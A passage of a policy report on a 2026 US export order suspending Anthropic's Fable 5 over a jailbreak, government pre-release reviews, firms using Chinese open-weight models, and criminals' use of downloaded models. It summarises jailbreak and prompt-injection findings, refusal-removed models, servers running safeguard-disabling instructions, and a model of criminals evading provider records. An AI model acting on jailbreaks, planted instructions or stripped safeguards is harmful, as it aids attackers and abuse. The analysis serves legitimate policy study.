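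Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that the flaws it found were minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its Kimi models. If these tests are right, the order withheld very little that attackers couldn't get from other models.

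But the tests are Anthropic's own, and the government hasn't published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who did the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic, however, says CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, before and after the company improved them. Both statements could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong but not strong enough for this model.

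### Is using an API an export?

The government used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters require no public consultation, and Kessler said other departments didn't have to approve this one.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. This regulation is an odd basis for the order, which also covered Canadians.

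It is also unclear whether an API customer receives an export. The law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic releases no such technology, since users see the model's answers but not its weights or code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

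Commerce could argue that access gives away part of the technology because it makes distillation possible. The essay replies that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein also considers the argument that an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might itself be an export, because export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking a Canadian's request for help with a contract, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't tell harmless requests from dangerous ones.

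Rozenshtein thinks export law fits a model's weights much better, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would not have affected ordinary API customers, who never receive them. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

### The staged return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 stayed unavailable to everyone. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

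Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve the other Mythos partners, but it was still coordinating with the government over which of them could regain access.

The product returned with a new filter, trained by Anthropic, that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for testing.

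### GPT-5.6 and the "voluntary" system

While Fable was unavailable, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it gave access to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI's own announcement, says only that OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI added that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

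After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

The official could cite an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order says that nothing in the section on this scheme authorises mandatory licensing. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's process. A developer that had just seen Anthropic lose two products would have good reason to agree to a government request.

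Critics on both the left and the right have therefore called the arrangement licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes this argument from the right. On the left, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main concern is secrecy, because a president could use unpublished rules to favour some companies or political allies over others.

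The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Customers therefore can't easily predict which future models the government might delay.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July, would give the government a more explicit power. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down leading models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

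### What a customer could learn from this

A provider or a government can end API access overnight, but downloaded weights keep working. A company running an open-weight model on its own server would have had no interruption on 12 June.

But nobody could have avoided the order by downloading Fable, because Anthropic has never published its weights. A company that wanted to be safe would have had to use a different, probably weaker model all year to avoid a 19-day interruption, during which Fable's customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8. Most companies would do better to keep using the best API and test in advance that their software also works with another model.

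Foreign customers have a stronger case for holding model weights. An American firm that loses Claude can turn to OpenAI, but a foreign government has to consider that Washington could restrict both companies at once. In late June it was restricting both companies' newest models, though their older ones remained on sale. A hospital or ministry that can't tolerate a long interruption may reasonably accept a weaker model that it runs itself as a backup.

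### What customers and governments did next

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to get the API back. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick to ask whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities and whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The questions matter because an order that removes one model does little if attackers can download an equivalent.

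Abroad, the order strengthened calls for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) argued for it in the Indian media two days after the order. The article was a proposal, published too soon for a government to have moved its systems.

Before the order, Leicht proposed that America's allies offer cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to leading models, which he doubts most countries can build today. A provider that broke the agreement would lose the power supply for an expensive data centre. If Washington imposed restrictions, American technology companies would lobby against them to protect their investments.

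Such a deal probably wouldn't have kept Fable running on 12 June, since Anthropic would still have had to obey the order, but it might have brought the model back sooner. A country that needs uninterrupted service would still want a model it can run itself, even if only for emergencies.

None of these responses was a completed move to independently run models. The lawsuit and the congressional letter were attempts to change how the government controls access, and Kohli and Leicht made recommendations for countries.

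### Two milder interruptions

Providers also cut off customers for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said it had received less than five days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf bought some capacity from Claude resellers and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's deal fell through, and Windsurf regained access after another company bought it in July.

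The retirement of an old model is more routine, and OpenAI's shutdown of GPT-5 in December 2026 is a typical example.

| Interruption | Notice | How long it lasted | What customers could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable 5 | None | 19 days | Older Claude models and other providers |
| Anthropic and Windsurf | Less than five days | About six weeks | Claude through resellers or users' own accounts |
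| OpenAI's retirement of GPT-5 | Six months | Permanent | Newer OpenAI models |

Of these interruptions, a model's retirement comes with the most notice, but it is the only one that is permanent. For many customers this doesn't matter, because the newer model is better. But a research group that needs to repeat an experiment, or a company that has spent months testing one version for a medical product, may need that exact version. These users have the most to gain from having their own copy of the weights.

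Windsurf had a different problem because its customers specifically wanted Claude. An open-weight model would have kept the product running, but customers might still have left.

### What independent users still depend on

Downloading a model removes the provider's power to switch it off, but the user still needs chips to run it. Most companies would rent them from a cloud company, which can also close their account. A foreign buyer of American chips also depends on export licences, and the US government has much more experience controlling exports of chips than of models.

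The user also depends on the developer's licence, which may limit commercial use, as Mistral's does for Large 4. Companies with lawyers and auditors usually comply with such licences, even when they might be able to break them unnoticed.

A downloaded model doesn't improve unless someone trains it further, and its developer may stop publishing new ones. This happened to companies that had built on Llama when Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private. Their old models still worked, but they would eventually have needed a different supplier to keep up with competitors.

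Governments can also regulate weights. Files that are already public may have some protection, because American export rules make an exception for widely distributed software. But Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints after a developer publishes a model. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include free speech protections, whether or not weights legally count as speech.

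If a government banned the use of an open-weight model, it couldn't delete every copy. But a bank or hospital would have to stop using the model, even though the files on its servers still worked.

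## Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor: companies that build on open-weight models

Several large American companies used open-weight models before the export order of June 2026, mainly because the models were cheap and easy to adapt.

Much of the evidence about these companies comes from politicians alarmed by the practice. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to its foreword, the committees spent seven months collecting documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). The table combines what the companies told the committees with what they have said publicly.

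| Company | Open-weight model | What it does | Who runs it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | Helps guests and hosts, summarises support cases | Airbnb, on a US provider's servers | Good, fast and cheap |
| DoorDash | Kimi K2.6 and other Chinese models | Lower-level AI work | DoorDash or a third-party host | Better quality at a lower cost |
| Anysphere | Kimi K2.5, retrained and sold as Composer 2 | Writes and edits code in Cursor | Fireworks AI, a third-party host, at least in part | Coding ability and efficient inference |

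Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

### A lower price at high volume

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent combined 13 models, including some from OpenAI and Google, but relied heavily on Qwen. According to Fortune (2025), he said Airbnb didn't use OpenAI's latest models much in production because faster and cheaper ones were available.

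At Airbnb, one customised Qwen model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb hasn't published what this costs, but a rough example shows why it would look for a cheap model. If each case takes 3,000 tokens to read and 200 to summarise, 250,000 summaries would cost $3,000 a day at Claude Sonnet 5's list prices, or about $1.1 million a year. The eight-GPU server from the Mistral Large 4 example costs $768 a day and could do the job with about a third of its capacity.

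Summarising a support call is also much easier than the work people buy Claude for, so a model far smaller than Large 4 could probably do it on less hardware. Summaries can wait until a GPU is free, which helps keep the servers busy at night. Using a small closed model would narrow the cost gap, since OpenAI and Google sell those cheaply too.

DoorDash splits its work between models. Quartz (2026) reported that its co-founder Andy Fang described giving lower-level work to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. He had also said that a Moonshot model offered "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", according to Fortune (2026).

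DoorDash tested one such split on 105 cases of code that needed review and published the results on its engineering blog. A "scout" model looks for possible problems, and a "reviewer" model makes the final judgement. The best pair combined an open-weight scout, Kimi K2.6, with a closed reviewer, Claude Fable 5. It found the largest share of the real problems, with serious ones counting for more. At the time, DoorDash was using Claude in both roles. That setup found 53.6% of the problems by the same weighted measure, compared with 30.7% for GPT-5.5 working without a scout.

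### Retraining the model

Anysphere needed a model's weights because it wanted to change them. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the team turned Kimi K2.5 into a model for a single task.

The team first compared possible starting models on coding knowledge, keeping track of a program's state, and how well they predicted Anysphere's own code. It also considered how efficiently each ran, and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

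It then continued the model's original training, but on text that was mostly code. Next, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. The tasks ran in simulated Cursor sessions with the same tools that customers use. The team rewarded correct, concise code and penalised bad habits, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

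It also wanted quick answers to easy requests without discouraging long work on hard ones, so it subtracted a penalty from the reward:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is the model's effort, a weighted total of the tokens and tool calls it used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. One more unit of effort adds about (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty, which shrinks as x grows. An unnecessary step therefore adds much more to the penalty in a task that needs three steps than in one that needs three hundred.

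Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a test built from Anysphere engineers' own coding sessions. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9%. The improvement looks smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, where Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% when Anysphere ran it, but Moonshot reports 73.0% for its own model. The extra training seems to have helped most with the kind of work customers use Cursor for.

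The successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi weights. It costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. At eight input tokens per output token, the average price is $0.72 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 5. A faster version costs as much as Claude Sonnet 5.

A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API can use only the training methods the provider offers. Anysphere instead adjusted every parameter of an open-weight model, using its own training software and its own definition of a good answer.

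### Did Anysphere run the model independently?

Anysphere wanted to scale up with its own model, as startups that run models independently are expected to want. However, it didn't do all the work itself.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Anysphere used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's hosted platform "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Anysphere ran the training, while Fireworks ran the inference it required, generating attempts that Anysphere's software then scored. After each training step, Anysphere sent Fireworks only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. A startup can therefore own a heavily modified model and still have a host do much of the work of running it.

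Lee Robinson, a vice president at Anysphere, which makes Cursor, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, Kimi K2.5, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. If so, Anysphere used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot had used on the base model, which few startups could match.

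Smaller companies have cheaper options. According to The Wire China (2025), Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief, released a tool in 2025 for customising existing open models, including eight versions of Qwen. A company can use a tool like this to fine-tune a model on its own support records without building a training system like Anysphere's.

### Less dependence on a competitor

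Anthropic and OpenAI supply models to Cursor and also sell coding tools that compete with it. They influence both Cursor's costs and the prices it has to match. They can also stop selling to Cursor, as Anthropic did with the coding tool Windsurf in 2025. Composer gives Anysphere a model to offer customers if a supplier raises its prices or withdraws.

The committee chairmen accept this concern as legitimate. In a July letter to DoorDash, they list "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers" among the reasons American companies choose Chinese models, along with capability, cost and customisation. The letter appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

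Anysphere has since found another way to reduce its dependence. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Anysphere on 14 August 2026. Cursor (2026) said the deal would give it access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs. Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reported that SpaceX paid $60 billion in stock and that the two companies were training a joint model from scratch. Open weights had let Anysphere build a competitive model before it had the resources to train one from scratch.

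Companies that keep using Chinese open-weight models may have a less reliable supply of new ones. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect the Chinese government to allow free release of basic models, review more advanced ones and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. Some new Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House report. Models that companies have already downloaded would still work, but they might have to pay for newer ones or go without.

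### Control over data and versions

Messages to a customer service agent can contain addresses, travel dates and complaints about named people. If Airbnb sent them to Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, Anthropic would by default keep them for at least 30 days. When Airbnb runs a model itself, it decides how long to keep the messages, within the limits of the law and its contract with the company that owns the servers.

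The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) made a similar distinction in an April letter to Airbnb. It warned that API access can send sensitive prompts to systems outside a company's control, where fragments may together reveal details of its business. The chairmen were worried about Chinese providers, which Chinese law can compel to help the state. By November, IANS reported, they had accepted that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when a company hosts the models on American servers.

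A company doesn't need its own servers to get this benefit. Many American users of Chinese models pay hosting companies to run them so that their data stays in the United States, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. They still have to trust the host with their prompts.

A fixed version can also matter when a model is hard to replace. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model, which it had built into a larger system, could take up to six months. That could use up all the notice OpenAI normally gives before it retires a generally available model. With a downloaded model, DoorDash can decide when to start the replacement.

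DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That threshold is low, since $5,000 would pay for less than a week on the eight-GPU server described above. DoorDash said it could switch away from most of these models almost immediately.

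### Hobbyists and researchers

Individuals who run models at home have some of the same motives. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run and modify open-weight models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to group them by topic, and picked much-discussed posts from the relevant groups. One researcher then read and categorised 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

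Members valued privacy, reliability and the chance to experiment. They also liked having a model that no company could change or withdraw, and some wanted to avoid restrictions they regarded as censorship. The main deterrents were that the collection of software tools was confusing and that closed models performed better, for example in languages other than English.

The members' costs varied widely. One reported spending $20 on electricity for work that would have cost $400 through an API, while another expected to need six years to recover the price of the hardware. Both can be true because the $20 excludes the price of the machine. Running a model adds much less expense for someone who already owns a powerful graphics card for games than for someone who buys one for the purpose.

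The study is better at identifying motives than at showing how common they are. Its findings on why people adopt open models come from 55 of the posts, and people who prefer APIs have little reason to join the forum. The posts also end in January 2025, so complaints about weak models may be out of date.

Academic researchers often need a model's weights because an ordinary API isn't enough for their work. In 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reviewed more than 250 scientific papers whose methods required access to weights, and identified seven kinds of use. CSET selected only papers that needed weights, so the review doesn't measure what share of AI research needs them.

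### How much use goes to open-weight models?

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading online library of open models over about a year, according to the House report. Download counts don't measure how much a model is used, because a company can serve a million customers from one download and some downloads are never used. Airbnb, for example, might have downloaded Qwen only a few times.

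Requests are a better measure. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models, Chinese open-weight models rose from almost nothing in late 2024 to nearly 30% of requests in some weeks of 2026, according to the newsletter Memorandum. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most businesses. They also buy API access, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies run the models themselves.

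Closed models still dominate business use when measured by spending, but spending can miss the use of open-weight models, as the companies in the House report show. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for Qwen, so its use of the model appears only in what it spends on servers.

The venture capitalist Martin Casado has estimated that a startup pitching to investors has about an 80% chance of using Chinese models if it uses open-weight ones. The estimate does not apply to American startups as a whole, because it leaves out those that don't use open-weight models or aren't pitching to investors.

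### What puts companies off

Some companies find open-weight models too weak. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) describes Comment.io, a new startup that found Chinese models still weren't good enough to justify saving a few dollars. Even a marketer for the Chinese developer MiniMax told the same reporter that leading closed models may be better for research and deep reasoning. He recommended MiniMax's model for repetitive coding, where he said it cost a tenth as much.

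The gap between open-weight and closed models is fairly small on general tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that the open ones reach a given level about four months later. It found that either kind would do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate of the delay is close to Epoch AI's. The delay is a minor inconvenience for a company that summarises phone calls, but it matters much more to one whose customers expect the best coding assistant available. This helps explain why Anysphere retrained Kimi before selling it.

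Difficult setup and idle hardware also discourage companies from running models themselves. They can avoid both by paying a host to run the same model, but they give up some control over data and model versions.

### The chairmen's security case

Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone companies bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that a model could be harder to remove, because a company can download it, adapt it and sell it under another name.

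Cursor's case supports the part of this argument about names. Anysphere launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi, and the connection became public only after an outside developer noticed an internal label in Cursor's API. Until then, customers who wanted to avoid Chinese models could not have known they were using one. Co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer in future.

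DoorDash's answers weaken the argument that Chinese models would be hard to remove. Replacing a model doesn't require physical work, as replacing phone-mast equipment does, and DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. Replacement is harder when a company has built other software around one model, but that can happen with a closed American model too.

The chairmen also object to how the models behave. Their letter to Airbnb cites a government test in which DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for similar American models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. This matters for an assistant that strangers can talk to, especially one that can issue refunds or open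 customer records. The risk is lower for a model that only summarises calls for Airbnb's staff, although a caller could still try to plant an instruction in the conversation.

These results are for DeepSeek, while Airbnb uses Qwen. The letter claims that Qwen has "identical structural vulnerabilities" because the same Chinese rules apply to Alibaba. Those shared rules are a reason to test Qwen, but they aren't evidence of how Airbnb's customised versions behave. The committees asked Airbnb for any security evaluations it had carried out.

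A finding from the security company CrowdStrike is more relevant to Cursor: DeepSeek's model was significantly more likely to write insecure code when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Customers install the code that Cursor writes, so a flaw could spread widely. Sensitive topics rarely come up in ordinary programming, and Anysphere's retraining may or may not have changed the behaviour. The company could check by giving Composer the same tasks with and without the sensitive terms. A deliberately hidden flaw would be much harder to find, because a tester wouldn't know which words to try.

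According to the foreword, an American AI developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public five months earlier, and the trend in Epoch AI's index suggested an open-weight model would take much longer to catch up. Attackers can download Zhipu's model whatever American companies do, so restricting Airbnb or DoorDash would not reduce this danger.

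### What the proposed bans would change

The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They don't propose a general ban, so Airbnb could presumably go on using Qwen to summarise support calls. A federal contractor whose programmers use Composer might have to stop using it.

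This narrower approach makes sense for systems where a hidden flaw could be disastrous, since a power company loses little by paying more for its model. A ban covering ordinary businesses would be harder to justify, because it would raise their costs and make them more dependent on a few American providers, and there is limited evidence that it would make their customers safer. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

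Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, makes the best argument against leaving the choice to companies. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies and utilities would always ignore security for a lower initial cost. A company that saves money by using a risky model keeps the savings, while its customers or the public may bear much of the damage.

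The chairmen concede that American developers don't yet offer the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese ones. One of their 12 recommendations is therefore a national effort to build American open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the aim is to spare American companies from choosing between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. Mistral Large 4, from Europe, is another option.

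The chairmen also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi on the day Composer 2 launched, and a company with strict security needs could avoid a model without everyone else having to do the same. A list can't show whether a model is safe, and a dishonest supplier could leave something out. But if the government later found a serious flaw in Qwen or Kimi, companies would at least know which products to check.

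## Criminal use of downloaded models: avoiding a provider's records

Criminals have some of the same reasons to download a model as Airbnb or a hobbyist, since they too want privacy and a model that nobody can withdraw. Some criminals do run models themselves, especially people who make sexual abuse imagery of children, but most of the cybercriminals that researchers can observe seem to use the same commercial products as everyone else.

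### What they avoid and what they give up

An API provider has a criminal's prompts and payment details. Besides refusing requests and closing the account, it can share what it knows with the authorities, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes.

Someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no records with a provider. The model may still refuse some requests, but no provider can close the user's account or tighten the filters later. A rented server gives less protection, because the cloud company knows who pays for it and can shut it down.

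The main drawback of running a downloaded model is lower quality. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, while Mozilla estimates four months. Both figures describe the best open-weight models, which need servers that cost hundreds of dollars a day. A criminal with a home computer has to use a much smaller model. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a study of AI servers that anyone on the internet could reach, found that the most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, less than a seventieth the size of Mistral Large 4.

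Secrecy can also cost money, because an API is now often cheaper for anyone who can't keep a large server busy. In Rethink Priorities' 2022 disinformation scenario, by contrast, running BLOOM was far cheaper than using the GPT-3 API, so a criminal could have both privacy and a low price.

### An illustrative trade-off

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a criminal's tasks succeed 60% of the time with an API model and 40% of the time with a local one. The API provider may also cut the criminal off before the task is finished. If the chance of that is c, the success rate with the API is:

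0.6 × (1 − c)

The local model is better when this is less than 0.4, which happens when c is more than one third. In general, the threshold is:

c* = 1 − (local success rate ÷ API success rate)

The threshold therefore depends on how much better the API model is at the task. The success rates in this table are all invented.

| Task | API model succeeds | Local model succeeds | Local is better if the chance of being cut off exceeds |
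|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, such as writing spam | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| The example above | 60% | 40% | 33% |
| Hard, such as finding a new software flaw | 30% | 5% | 83% |

This suggests that criminals would run their own models for easy work that providers try to block. They would use APIs for work that is too hard for a local model or looks innocent enough for the provider to allow.

The example leaves out several things, including that a criminal who loses one account may get another. With two accounts, the criminal fails to finish only if the provider closes both, so the success rate is 0.6 × (1 − c²) and the threshold rises from 33% to about 58%. With five accounts, the threshold is about 80%.

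It also leaves out the risk of punishment, and that risk makes the API less attractive. If the chance of being cut off is 10%, the API succeeds 54% of the time, 14 percentage points more than the local model. But if being arrested is 20 times as bad for the criminal as a success is good, a chance of arrest just 0.7 percentage points higher cancels that advantage. A criminal the police can't reach may ignore this risk.

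The example also leaves out the price of hardware, the time needed to set up a model, and any useful work the criminal gets from the API before losing access.

### Abuse imagery

The evidence that offenders run models on their own computers is strongest for child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such imagery and works to remove it, has described this practice since 2023. That year, its technology chief, Dan Sexton, said the IWF believed the material it had seen was made with open-source software that offenders had downloaded, modified and run locally, according to CARE's *Open source AI is being used by paedophiles* (2023).

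The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Developers released several open-source video models in 2025, which immediately became popular with offenders, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The IWF says these models may have contributed to the increase, but the count also depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports to them.

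Offenders seem to run models locally partly for secrecy. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) lists the anonymity of locally run models among the factors that make offending easier. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) says that offline use makes detection and enforcement exceptionally difficult.

This is what one would expect from the trade-off. Commercial providers try to block these requests, and their records could be evidence of a serious crime. Offenders also have little use for the abilities that distinguish the leading closed models, such as completing long programming tasks.

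Some people still choose the convenience of a commercial service over avoiding a provider's records. The IWF found companion websites that offered sexual conversations with simulated child characters and could generate illegal images. Members of the public had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. In early 2026, people also used the image generator of Grok, a commercial chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. When a commercial product has weak safeguards, its users have less reason to download a model.

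### Hackers and open models

There is less evidence that hackers prefer to run their own models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attackers who use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a marked increase in such attacks since September. The NCSC linked the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

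The resellers in that phrase sell access to models that run on a provider's servers, so the warning is evidence for both kinds of use. Martin doesn't say which is more common. The word "cheap" also suggests that some attackers choose open models for their price. These attackers may be buying access from a third-party host, which would leave records.

According to the NCSC, the new attacks are easy for victims to detect, so the attackers may not be very worried about leaving traces. However, a victim can notice an attack without finding out who is behind it.

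The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days scanning the internet for servers running Ollama, a program that lets people run open-weight models on their own hardware. They found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. At least 201 of them, about 0.1%, used standard instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could read the instructions on only some of the servers.

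Reuters reported a higher figure from the same research in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, which LexisNexis reposted. It said the researchers could see the instructions for about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm. That is about 2% of all the models they observed, and the true share could be higher if some hidden instructions were also harmful.

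Neither figure measures what criminals prefer. The researchers counted servers, and many of those with harmful instructions may never have been used for a crime. They could also find only servers that strangers could reach, and a careful criminal would keep a server private.

The study is better evidence of a different danger, that criminals can use models other people have downloaded. Intruders could easily take over these servers to produce spam or disinformation, according to the Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026). The owner would pay for the electricity, and no provider would check the requests. In August 2025, Google's researchers found malware that used AI tools on victims' own computers, according to SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware*.

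Models that never refuse are also becoming easier to find. The model-hosting site Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models that have been modified with one popular technique to remove their refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. The report describes someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing, and a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls.

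These are anecdotes, as NPR acknowledges in its report, and the number of available models is weak evidence of who uses them. Security researchers use such models to study attacks, police could use them to simulate terrorist plots, and some people only want to make pornography.

### What cybercriminals say to each other

The best evidence about ordinary cybercriminals comes from their own conversations. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas collected 97,895 cybercrime forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that matched AI-related search terms. They read about 3,200 closely, and one of the three researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later added threads up to July 2026.

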